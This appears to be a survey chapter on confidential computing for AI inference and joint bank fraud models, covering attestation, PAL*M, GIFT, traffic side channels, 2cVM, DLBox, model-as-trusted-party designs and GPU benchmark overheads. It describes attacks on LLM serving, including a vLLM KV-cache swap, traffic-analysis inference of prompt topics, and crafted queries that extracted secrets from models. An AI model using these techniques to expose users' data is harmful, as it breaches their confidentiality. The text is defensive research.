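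The bank could also pay an outside auditor to read the code, which suits a company without staff who can do it. The audit applies only to the version the auditor examined, so the auditor has to state that version's measurement, and each update needs a new review. The bank must also trust the auditor's skill and independence.

NVIDIA doesn't expect most customers to go this far. It proposes that the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, without unrestricted access to each other's code. It adds that high-assurance deployments may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds, especially for code that handles customers' data. The bank's loader is such code. A signature would show who made the loader, but not what it does with prompts. Limiting its network connections would help more, although a malicious loader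 could still hide data in permitted traffic.

### PAL\*M: attesting what a model did

Ordinary attestation also provides little information about the work a program has done. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds signed evidence about individual operations, such as training a model, fine-tuning it or answering a prompt. The prototype runs on an Intel TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100.

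For each answer, a measuring program inside the VM hashes the prompt, the model, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and the response. It adds the GPU's attestation evidence and a challenge that shows the request is fresh, and the processor includes all of this in its signed quote. A bank could later use the quote to show an auditor that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular loan file. With a second quote from the fine-tuning stage, it could also show which data was used to fine-tune the model. A trusted authority has to supply reference hashes, since a hash alone doesn't show whether the model or dataset is the approved one.

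Large training datasets stay on the host's disk, where the host could change a record after the program had hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. Training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order, so PAL\*M turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, modulo a 2,048-bit prime. If three records become 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. Each record's hash also covers its position in the dataset, so the product changes if the host returns record 8 when the program requests record 5.

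How much PAL\*M slows a job depends on how much other work the machine is doing. In fine-tuning, PAL\*M's measurements and related delays took at most 2.3% of the total time. A session of 50 prompts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 256 seconds instead of 227. For a single prompt, the time rose from about 15 seconds to 43, mostly because PAL\*M has to hash the whole model, which takes about as long for one prompt as for 50. When a dataset was prepared from disk, overhead took 38% of the total time. All these comparisons are with a TDX machine, so they leave out the overhead of TDX itself.

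The researchers also modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. It confirmed that a host can't forge or replay the evidence, provided that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works and the attacker uses neither side channels nor physical access. This is good evidence for the protocol, but it doesn't solve the logging problem. PAL\*M can prove that the model produced the answer but not that the software made no other copy of the prompt, so someone still has to read the software in the VM.

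### GIFT: keeping users of one serving system apart

Many customers usually share one copy of a model, because a GPU is most efficient when it processes several requests at once. A TEE separates these customers from the host but not from each other. In 2023, a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated a deliberate version. They used a known flaw in older releases of vLLM to replace the function that finds each request's KV cache. The replacement always returned the first user's cache, so the GPU ran only its normal programs but on the wrong data. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice.

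Their remedy, GIFT, gives the serving software only ciphertext. This works because that software schedules requests and moves data around but rarely needs to read the data. The user's device tokenizes the prompt and encrypts each token with that user's key. A separate program of 5,600 lines, called the monitor, holds the keys and decrypts tokens just before they go to the GPU.

The monitor records which user owns each segment of GPU memory. The researchers analysed the GPU's programs, known as kernels, ahead of time and wrote rules for how data moves through each one. For example, a kernel that adds a fixed list of numbers to every row should pass each user's row only to the matching output row. Before a kernel starts, the monitor applies that kernel's rules to the actual memory addresses. It blocks any kernel that would mix two users' data, and it encrypts each result with the owner's key.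 The checks run on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier kernels, so they add little delay.

In a second version, GIFT-CC, the monitor runs in a confidential VM with a confidential GPU, and the serving software stays outside. This partly solves the logging problem, because if a developer adds a line to vLLM that records every prompt, it records ciphertext. The bank no longer needs to trust vLLM's millions of lines of code, but it still has to trust the monitor, a Linux kernel of about a million lines, and NVIDIA's driver and closed-source runtime.

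Without a TEE, GIFT reduced the number of requests a system could serve by at most 4.1%. GIFT-CC reduced it by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Most of this reduction came from NVIDIA's encryption between processor and GPU. Compared with the same hardware protection without GIFT, the reduction was at most 2.4%. Shi and colleagues tested GIFT-CC on one H100, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the reduction for the largest models is unknown.

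The rules are the weakest part. The researchers wrote them partly by hand, for 29 families of kernels, and checked them against a C++ translation of the GPU code. If a kernel's source is unavailable, a developer has to infer the rule from sample runs, which could miss a leak. GIFT also doesn't address side channels.

### What the size and timing of traffic reveal

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its length. With the ciphers that web connections commonly use, the encrypted text is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Most chat services send the answer in small pieces as the model generates it, so anyone who can see the packets learns roughly how long each piece is and when the model produced it. A TEE doesn't change this, because the host still carries the traffic. An internet provider between the bank and the data centre can see it too.

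McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings, then tested them on wordings the classifiers had never seen. They projected the results to a network where about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. In this projection, for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

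A bank would not want its host to know that it had started asking about money laundering. Still, the 10,000-to-1 figure is extrapolated from a smaller test, and a bank's long documents may produce different patterns from one-line questions. Eavesdroppers may also learn more than the topic. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of responses from the lengths of their tokens. *NetEcho* (2025) examines seven common ways of deploying models, some with defences, and finds six kinds of traffic pattern that an attacker could exploit.

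For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small models. From the encrypted traffic alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It placed the prompt in one of six categories, such as summarization or code generation, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. For groups of AI agents working together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. These figures probably overstate the danger in practice, because the attacker had labelled examples of every possible answer and the 60,000 exchanges used only 60 different prompts. A real eavesdropper would also encounter prompts that fit none of the categories.

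Providers can disguise the traffic in several ways. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect on models from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini family, using a score that would be 100% for a perfect classifier:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
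| Packet injection | Mixes in fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They chose this example because it resisted the countermeasures. Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. Packet injection doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. The researchers thought padding like OpenAI's and Microsoft's probably made current attacks impractical, but that better attacks could overcome it.

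A bank that reviews loan files in bulk can more simply request each answer all at once, since it doesn't need to watch the answer appear word by word. An eavesdropper then sees only the answer's total length and the time taken, and padding every answer to the same length would hide the real length.

### The cryptographic assumption

Attestation works only if nobody except the chip can produce its signature. An attacker who could forge that signature could pass off an ordinary computer as a TEE and receive the bank's files and the provider's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list forgery among the risks that every confidential inference system inherits, along with breaks in the ciphers that protect memory, weights and prompts. A weakness in the hash function could also defeat attestation if it let an attacker build a harmful program with the same measurement as an approved one.

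Intel specifies ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, for signing TDX quotes. Its security depends on a private key being hard to calculate from the matching public key. An attacker can also obtain a private key without calculating it from the public key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which an older AMD server chip derives its signing keys.

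On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Post-quantum schemes are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so the announcement does not show whether attestation signatures are affected.

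Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) had endorsed the US government's call for a faster move. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all run large clouds, also signed it, but AMD, Intel and NVIDIA did not.

A cloud company can't replace attestation signatures without the chipmakers. It can change the encryption of a web connection with a software update, but the attestation key comes from the chip and its firmware. AMD lists post-quantum support for its EPYC 9006 processors as "LMS only". LMS is a signature scheme built from hash functions, in which each key can sign only a limited number of messages. That suits firmware updates, which a manufacturer signs rarely, better than attestation reports, which a busy server may sign constantly.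 AMD's entry does not mention attestation reports. Intel (2026) says it was the first processor maker to put "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" in its platforms, but that does not establish that TDX quotes have stopped using ECDSA.

Two NIST standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, could replace it. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices, as fast but needing careful protection against side channels. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which makes it the more cautious choice, but signing takes longer and the signatures are larger. *AMORT-V1* notes that this overhead recurs with every report.

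A post-quantum label doesn't guarantee security either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though it affected no production system.

An attacker could copy the encrypted weights or the bank's traffic today and wait for a way to decrypt them. Changing the signatures would not protect those copies. The bank therefore has reason to ask for post-quantum key exchange on its connections now, even if the chips can't yet put post-quantum signatures on their attestation reports. Those signatures are less urgent because a forged report can deceive the bank only in a future session.

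## Prototypes for companies that do not trust each other

A scammer who spreads deposits over two banks may look ordinary to both, so banks have a reason to combine their records. Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026).

Suppose Bank A and Bank B want to train a fraud model on both banks' transactions, or query such a model about accounts at both banks, but neither may see the other's customer records. A confidential VM prevents the host from reading the data, but it doesn't protect Bank B's records from code that Bank A wrote and that runs inside the VM.

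### What the banks agree on, and how they check it

Before uploading anything, the two banks have to agree on which code will run, which outputs may leave the TEE, and who receives each one. They might approve a particular scoring program and let each bank collect risk scores only for its own accounts. The agreement also has to cover logs and error messages, because an error message can expose a bank's data by quoting a faulty record.

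Each bank then checks the attestation for itself before releasing the key to its encrypted transactions. But an ordinary launch measurement may not cover what the banks agreed about outputs and recipients.

### Two-Way Confidential VMs

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that writes the participants' agreement into a file called the Commitment Manifest. The manifest lists the participants, their pieces of code, the connections between those pieces, the data each piece may read, and the outputs each participant may collect.

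The prototype has two layers of isolation. The outer layer is an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM. Inside it, each company's code runs as a separate WebAssembly component. WebAssembly is a portable program format that confines code to its own memory and to functions it has declared in advance. Bank A's component can't read Bank B's data unless the manifest connects them.

A run goes as follows:

1. One bank sends the agreed manifest to the attestation agent, a program inside the VM that both banks have examined. The agent locks the manifest and rejects any replacement.
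2. Each bank sends a nonce. The agent generates a key pair, has the processor include hashes of the nonce and the public key in its attestation report, and signs the manifest with the private key.
3. Each bank's own software checks the report, the nonce, the signature and the text of the manifest. Only then does it send the bank's data or code.
4. The agent quarantines each component it receives and compares the system functions the component requests with those the manifest allows. It discards a component that asks for more.
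5. When everything has arrived, the agent joins the components, runs them, and gives each bank only the outputs that the manifest assigns to it.

The working files stay in memory and disappear when the VM shuts down.

Commercial data clean rooms serve a similar purpose. They let companies analyse their combined data under agreed rules and receive only agreed results. In Microsoft's version, Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a specification lists the permitted data sources, applications and destinations. Thijsman and colleagues argue that this controls only what enters and leaves the clean room, since applications inside appear to see each other's data, and that participants can later vote to change the specification. They have a patent pending on 2cVM, so this is a competitor's view. Allowing changes by vote is also useful, because changing anything in a locked 2cVM means starting again and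 uploading everything. *Sharing is caring* (2026) describes a related prototype for Arm processors, which attests the channels between separate TEEs so that participants need not trust the code in each one.

Thijsman and colleagues measured how much running time each layer adds:

| Test | WebAssembly alone | Confidential VM alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 5.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
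| Recognizing handwritten digits | 12.1% | 20.4% | 14.4% |
| Reading a whole database table | About 50% | About 3% | About 50% |
| Looking up scattered database records | About 100% | About 3% | About 100% |

The two banks' result would probably be closer to the last row, because matching accounts means accessing scattered locations in memory. In a harsher test of this kind of access, on data too large for the processor's cache, WebAssembly was about 13 times slower. All the tests ran on one or two virtual processor cores without a GPU, so they don't show how much the design would slow down a large language model.

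The prototype shows that the design works, but it isn't ready for real customers' records. It doesn't encrypt its connections or verify who is submitting data, and it has had no formal audit. Its security evaluation is based on analysis of the design, with no reported attempts to break in.

Better engineering could fix those gaps, but it couldn't let a company recall data it has already released. If Bank B learns of a flaw the day after a run, it can refuse the next run, but it can't take back results that Bank A has already downloaded. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge this as a general limitation of systems based on attestation.

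Thijsman and colleagues also acknowledge that the manifest controls which channels exist but not what the components send through them. Suppose Bank A's component is allowed to output a risk score for each of Bank A's accounts. It could report 0.7300418823, where 0.73 is the score and the remaining digits are an account number from Bank B. The researchers suggest adding filters that inspect outputs, but have not built them.

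### How two permitted totals reveal one customer

Results can leak data even if the hardware has no flaws and nobody has tampered with the code. Suppose the banks let each other ask for the total value of suspicious transfers in any group of at least 100 customers. Bank A asks about all 240 of Bank B's customers in one village, and the answer is €193,000. It then asks about the same customers without the dentists, and the answer is €181,500. By subtracting, Bank A learns that the dentists' suspicious transfers total €11,500, even if there are fewer than 100 dentists.

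The village has only one dentist, so Bank A now knows that the dentist's suspicious transfers come to €193,000 − €181,500 = €11,500. Both groups had more than 100 members, both answers were correct, and every attestation check passed. A higher minimum group size would not help, because comparing the total for 10,000 people with the total for 9,999 of them would reveal just as much.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leakage by adding random noise to the answers. It requires that adding or removing any one customer changes the probability of any answer only slightly. A randomized program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one customer, and any set S of possible answers,

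Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here exp(ε) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the data would have no effect on the answers, making them useless.

For a total, a program can meet this requirement by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. The scale of the noise, which is its average distance from zero, is the most that one customer can change the total, divided by ε. If the banks count at most €20,000 for any customer and choose ε = 0.5 for each answer, the scale is €20,000 / 0.5 = €40,000.

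Bank A might now receive €174,000 for the whole village and €208,000 without the dentist. Subtracting the second from the first gives the dentist minus €34,000 of suspicious transfers, which is impossible. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of €80,000, far more than the dentist's true €11,500. The ε values of the two answers add up to 1, so the dentist's data can change the probability of getting both answers by a factor of at most 2.718. If Bank A had thought it equally likely that the dentist had suspicious transfers or had none, the two answers could raise its estimate of the probability that he had some to 73% at most.

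The noise and the cap both make the answer less accurate. The noise causes an average error of €40,000, which is about 21% of the village's total and may make the answer useless. The same error would be only 0.08% of a €50 million total for a large city. The cap makes the program undercount anyone with more than €20,000 of suspicious transfers.

The banks also have to limit the number of questions. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 5, and exp(5) is about 148, which is little protection. A 2cVM keeps no record of its earlier answers after it shuts down, but each bank has to send its data again for the next run, so Bank B could keep its own count and stop taking part when the agreed total is used up.

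Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, measured how much the noise added for differential privacy changed a simple statistic, the length that 90% of a set of 2,000 news articles did not exceed. The noisy answer was 1,556 tokens and the true one was 1,539, an error of about 1%. A developer would have chosen the same training settings with either. Fraud detection could suffer more, because a new scam may affect only a handful of customers, and differential privacy hides patterns that depend on so few people.

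### DLBox: keeping data out of a trained model

Suppose the two banks hire a specialist company to train the fraud model, and the company keeps the finished model. The output is then millions of weights instead of a single total, which leaves far more room to hide data.

*DLBOX*, a paper by Hur, Kim and colleagues from the 2025 NDSS security conference, lists several ways a dishonest developer could do this. The simplest is to write customer records directly into the model's weights. A subtler method is to adjust the training so that the weights come to resemble chosen records while the model still detects fraud. The developer could also compare two versions of the model that differ by one customer's contribution and work backwards to that customer's record.

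Hur and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out leakage completely, because a model that has learned from the data must contain some information about it. Their system, DLBox, instead tries to allow only honest training. It relies on the idea that honest training looks for common patterns and so has no reason to single out particular records. This leads to three rules:

- Every record goes through the same preparation.
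- The program calculates the model's error in the same way for every record, and derives from it the gradient, a list of how much and in which direction to change each weight.
- Only the combined gradients of all the records may change the model.

In DLBox, the developer's code runs in a separate process from the data. The code holds references to transactions instead of the transactions themselves, and it calls trusted software in a confidential VM to perform each operation. DLBox logs the operations applied to each record, compares these histories, and releases the model only if the training followed the rules.

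Hur and colleagues tested known attacks on several image datasets. The table shows how many of 60,000 small photographs a developer could recover from one released model as the checks became stricter.

| What the data owner checks | Photographs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 |
| The file is in a model format | 17,060 |
| The model also performs its task well | 2,470 |
| The developer also doesn't deliberately make the model memorize data | About 3 |
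| The training follows DLBox's rules | 0 |

A bank that plans to approve a model on the basis of how well it detects fraud should be worried by the third row. The zero in the last row means the attacks produced no recognizable photograph. The test did not count smaller leaks, such as revealing whether a particular person was in the data, which a bank may also have to keep secret.

The rules also have a gap. A developer who already knows that a customer is a dentist in a certain village could add a preparation step that blanks out every record without those details. The rules allow this because the step is the same for every record, but only the dentist's record then affects the model. Hur and colleagues acknowledge this attack and note that it exposes only people the developer already knows something about.

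The rules can also block legitimate work. Fraud is rare, so a developer may want to train the model on each fraudulent transaction several times. DLBox's rule for updating the model forbids this, though Hur and colleagues suggest relaxing it to allow repetition if every example in a category is repeated the same number of times.

DLBox added 4% to training time on average for image models and about 2% for language models. The worst case was 38%, for a very small model. But Hur and colleagues tested it on an ordinary GPU that they assumed was trustworthy, so these figures exclude the overhead of protecting data on the GPU. They say that a confidential GPU would not change the design.

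Bing and colleagues object that DLBox handles only training. Their system, INTCC, also lets analysts explore data interactively, and it labels each result by sensitivity to decide which results can be released. Fine-tuning language models took less than 5% longer than in an ordinary confidential container, and data analysis took 6% to 17% longer. INTCC doesn't stop covert channels, so a dishonest analyst could still leak a secret by varying how long an operation takes.

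Differential privacy can also be applied during training, usually by adding noise to the gradients, but the banks then need evidence that the developer added the noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a TEE on the processor generates the noise and updates the model, while an untrusted GPU does most of the arithmetic. The TEE recalculates part of the GPU's work to catch cheating.

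### A language model as the trusted third party

Some comparisons depend on meaning. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives the example of two banks comparing their lists of flagged accounts. One list includes a shell company routing funds, and the other includes a front business with pass-through transfers. A program that looks for identical entries finds no match, but an expert whom both banks trusted could read the two lists and tell them that they are seeing the same kind of fraud.

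*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this role to an AI model in a setup called a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME). The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. For the banks, the prompt might ask whether both lists contain the same type of fraud, with only YES or NO allowed as an answer. The environment must enforce these limits, let the parties verify them, and keep nothing from one run to the next. The model must also be good enough at the task.

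A single YES or NO reveals very little, but twenty can distinguish between about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. If Bank A could submit a different one-item list in each run, it could learn a good deal about Bank B's list. The banks would need to limit the number of runs, as they would with totals.

The TCME paper argues for an idea but does not present a working system. Shumailov and colleagues say that a TCME's guarantees are weaker than those of secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic way to calculate a joint result without pooling the inputs. A TCME depends on how a model behaves rather than on the mathematical proofs that support multiparty computation. They also point out that the H100 has no mechanism to guarantee that it keeps nothing between runs, so operators may have to turn it off and on.

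In a small test, Gemini 1.5 Flash checked whether colourings of random networks gave connected points different colours, and was right only 35% of the time. It is a small model from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do. The model succeeded more often at writing a program to do the checking, so a TCME could leave precise calculations to ordinary code.

Duddu and He built a version of the idea with an Intel TDX confidential VM, an H100 and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to find the categories shared by several private lists of short encyclopedia entries. The secrets were details such as names, places and dates. When the researchers wrote queries designed to extract secrets, between 49% and 100% of the answers disclosed one, depending on the model. Even ordinary queries led to disclosures in 6% to 21% of answers. The TEE worked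 correctly throughout, but the models included the secrets in answers they were permitted to give.

The researchers then trained the models to resist such queries and added another model to inspect each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Disclosures fell to between 2% and 4% for both kinds of query. Inspecting each answer took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting took another 29.4 seconds. One model also became noticeably worse at finding the shared categories.

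Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, but a bank might disagree, since a 2% rate means 20 disclosures per thousand answers. They also say the true rate could be higher, because they counted only secrets that an automatic tool had labelled. Restricting the model to YES or NO looks safer than letting it write freely and trying to remove secrets afterwards.

### Federated learning: sharing updates instead of records

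In federated learning, the records never leave the banks. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends the resulting weight changes, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends the improved model back.

An update can still expose the records behind it. Take a simple model that calculates a risk score by multiplying each fact about a customer by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. With a common training method, the gradient for each weight is the model's error multiplied by that fact, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself. Suppose a customer has 3 failed logins and 12 transfers, and the score is too high by 0.2. The gradients are 0.6, 2.4 and 0.2. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third to recover the 3 and the 12.

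For larger models, an attacker can start with a made-up record and adjust it until its gradient matches the one they intercepted. Combining many customers' gradients makes this much harder. Hur and colleagues cite earlier work that found it almost impossible to reconstruct images from gradients averaged over ten images.

Secure aggregation goes further and lets the server learn only the combined update from all the banks. But if there are only two banks, each can work out the other's update from the average. If Bank A changed a weight by 0.2 and the average change is 0.5, then Bank B must have changed it by 0.8. To prevent this, the banks would need to bring in more participants or add noise.

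Federated learning also has trouble tracing money that moves between banks, because no single bank's records show the whole chain of transfers. Pooling the records in a TEE would reveal the chain, but every record would then depend on the same hardware protection.

The two methods can also work together. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a system for Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Each bank trains on its own data, and a server running in a TEE combines the updates using secure aggregation. The TEE is meant to hide the updates from the server's operator, but every bank still receives the finished model, which could leak data.

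Swift (2025) reported that, in trials with 13 financial institutions, a model trained by federated learning on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. This is good evidence that banks can run such a system together and that sharing could improve detection. But the artificial transactions contained no real customer data to expose, and their frauds may be easier to recognize than real ones. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

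## Benchmarks: what the protection costs in speed

The tests of 2cVM and DLBox left out the slowdown from protecting a GPU. To measure that slowdown, researchers run the same model twice on the same hardware, once in an ordinary virtual machine (VM) and once in a confidential VM with the GPU in confidential mode. Protection reduces speed by 1 to 3% in the best recent results, but by as much as a third or more on the same chips when the software is unmodified.

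### One B200 server, measured both ways

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Khan, Asad and Grunseid, gives the most detailed comparison. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, though they also reported large ones.

The test server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. The protected and unprotected runs used the same disks, model files and GPUs. The serving software was either vLLM or SGLang, a similar open-source program. The table shows how much the protection reduced throughput, the number of tokens generated per second.

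| Model and software | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, unmodified SGLang | 1 | 2–3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | Typically about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | About 3% |

Most of the loss in the first row comes from one optimization that stops working in confidential mode. A model generates answers in steps, each adding one token to every request in the batch. SGLang normally copies the new tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the encrypted staging buffer and SGLang has to wait for it to finish, so the GPU sits idle between steps. With 64 requests at once, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%.

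Nemotron's design prevents this overlap even on an ordinary machine, so it had little speed to lose. NVIDIA's patches move the copy to a separate thread so that SGLang can keep running during it.

The single-GPU rows compare different models, which may exaggerate what the patches achieve. A fixed delay slows a 72-billion-parameter model proportionally less than an 8-billion-parameter one, because each step takes longer. But Khan and colleagues report that the patches cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed, so most of the improvement probably does come from the patches.

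The MiniMax figures are for 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time. The bank would send long loan files and might want only a short verdict on each. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4%. Khan and colleagues explain that the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they read the prompt, and this exchange takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. However, a run with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers showed no loss, which doesn't fit that explanation. It was a single run, and single runs varied by about two percentage points.

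The slowdown also depends on how the model is divided among GPUs. In separate tests with 32,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, MiniMax lost 14.5% of its speed when pairs of GPUs shared the attention calculations, which relate each token to the earlier ones. Qwen3.5-397B lost 1.9% when each GPU did these calculations alone. The bank should therefore ask for a benchmark that uses its own prompt and answer lengths.

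### Higher losses on an H100

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, tested an older GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They ran Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on a Google Cloud machine with one H100.

In their first test, requests arrived at a fixed rate of ten per second for Mistral and five for Qwen.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
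|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, unprotected | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second, protected | 1,239 | 820 |
| Throughput lost | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Increase in average time to first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |

The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected speed. The table uses the unprotected speed as the divisor so that its losses can be compared with those for the B200.

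Mistral's average time to first token rose from 280 to 341 seconds, and even the lower figure is too slow for a chatbot. In the second test, Mistral completed only about 1.5 requests per second at high load, so requests arriving at ten per second would have formed a long queue. The extra minute was probably mostly time in that queue, and the protection would add much less delay to a lightly loaded service.

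The second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. Mistral's throughput levelled off at 80 to 100 simultaneous requests with or without protection. But protection lowered Qwen's maximum throughput from 1.01 requests per second, reached at about 40 simultaneous requests, to 0.84, reached at 32.

At 32 requests, the protected server was therefore already full while the ordinary one still had room. The median time to first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without. A company that tested only at light load would miss this delay. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point and then finding each model's limit. They do not name the serving software, so it is unclear how much patches could have reduced the loss.

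### A formula for the slowdown

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Khan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU, and among GPUs.

Each time the processor submits work to the GPU, the command crosses an encrypted channel. On one B200, a submission took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. A step needs about the same number of submissions for 64 requests as for eight, so the added time per request shrinks as the batch grows. The delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs doesn't shrink this way, because a larger batch produces more traffic.

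A simplified version of their model is:

added time per step ≈ N × h + T × r

Here N is the number of submissions in a step and h is the extra time for each. T is the time an unprotected step spends waiting for data from other GPUs, and r is the fraction by which encryption lengthens that wait.

r is calculated from the speed at which GPUs combine their partial results. That speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, so the same exchange takes 185/156 = 1.19 times as long, and r is 0.19. The paper describes the drop in speed as 10%, but those figures give 16%.

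Take a small interactive batch first. Eight users share Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, running unmodified vLLM. An unprotected step takes 4.51 milliseconds and involves about 185 submissions. With only one GPU, T is zero:

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The step now takes 6.78 milliseconds, close to the 6.79 that Khan and colleagues measured, and throughput falls by 33%. The added time is 0.28 milliseconds per token when spread over eight users, and would be 0.035 milliseconds over 64.

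Software can also reduce N. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the processor can start with one command. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step as a graph cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. vLLM records the step in pieces, so 185 submissions remain.

For a large model, take MiniMax on eight GPUs with 32 requests. Its unprotected throughput implies a step of about 12.4 milliseconds. The researchers found that a submission costs about 31 microseconds in an eight-GPU system, but they do not give N or T for this case. Suppose that a step needs five submissions and spends 1.5 milliseconds waiting for data from other GPUs:

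5 × 0.031 + 1.5 × 0.19 ≈ 0.44 milliseconds

By the formula, throughput would fall by 3.4%, within the measured range of 2.8 to 3.6%. This agreement does not test the formula, since two of the inputs are assumptions. The risk for a buyer is the time GPUs spend waiting for each other. If that took up half of each step, the loss would be nearly 10%. Running MiniMax on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

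In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested vLLM on NVIDIA's newer B300. They work for Phala, which is also in the confidential computing business. They too found that communication was the problem, but they traced the slowdown to six small copies in each step, not to the submission of commands. Each copy took 1,389 microseconds with protection and 32 without, so h can be far higher than 12 when the operation is a copy.

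vLLM tries to overlap these copies with other work, which helps on ordinary hardware but slowed the confidential version. Changing one setting to turn this off raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on the unprotected machine.

The explanation for the slowdown in GPU-to-GPU traffic is also in doubt. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between B300s and 9 to 13 between older H200s, which don't encrypt those links. Part of the delay therefore seems to be a fixed overhead on each exchange rather than a result of encryption. Either way, a service loses less speed if it splits the model over fewer GPUs.

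### Why published figures differ so much

Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, which serves AI models from TEEs, reported some of the largest slowdowns. With unmodified vLLM on eight B300s, a single short request to the Kimi K2.6 model took 118% longer per token. With 32 long requests at once, the increase was 49%. But TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving program, which the company has adapted for confidential mode, cut the overhead to about 1% for some models.

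The overhead also depends on the software version. Schambach and colleagues, who designed EnclaveX, tested an H200 with a TensorRT-LLM release from early 2025 and found throughput overheads of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. Because that software is now old, the bank shouldn't expect the same overheads from a well-maintained service today.

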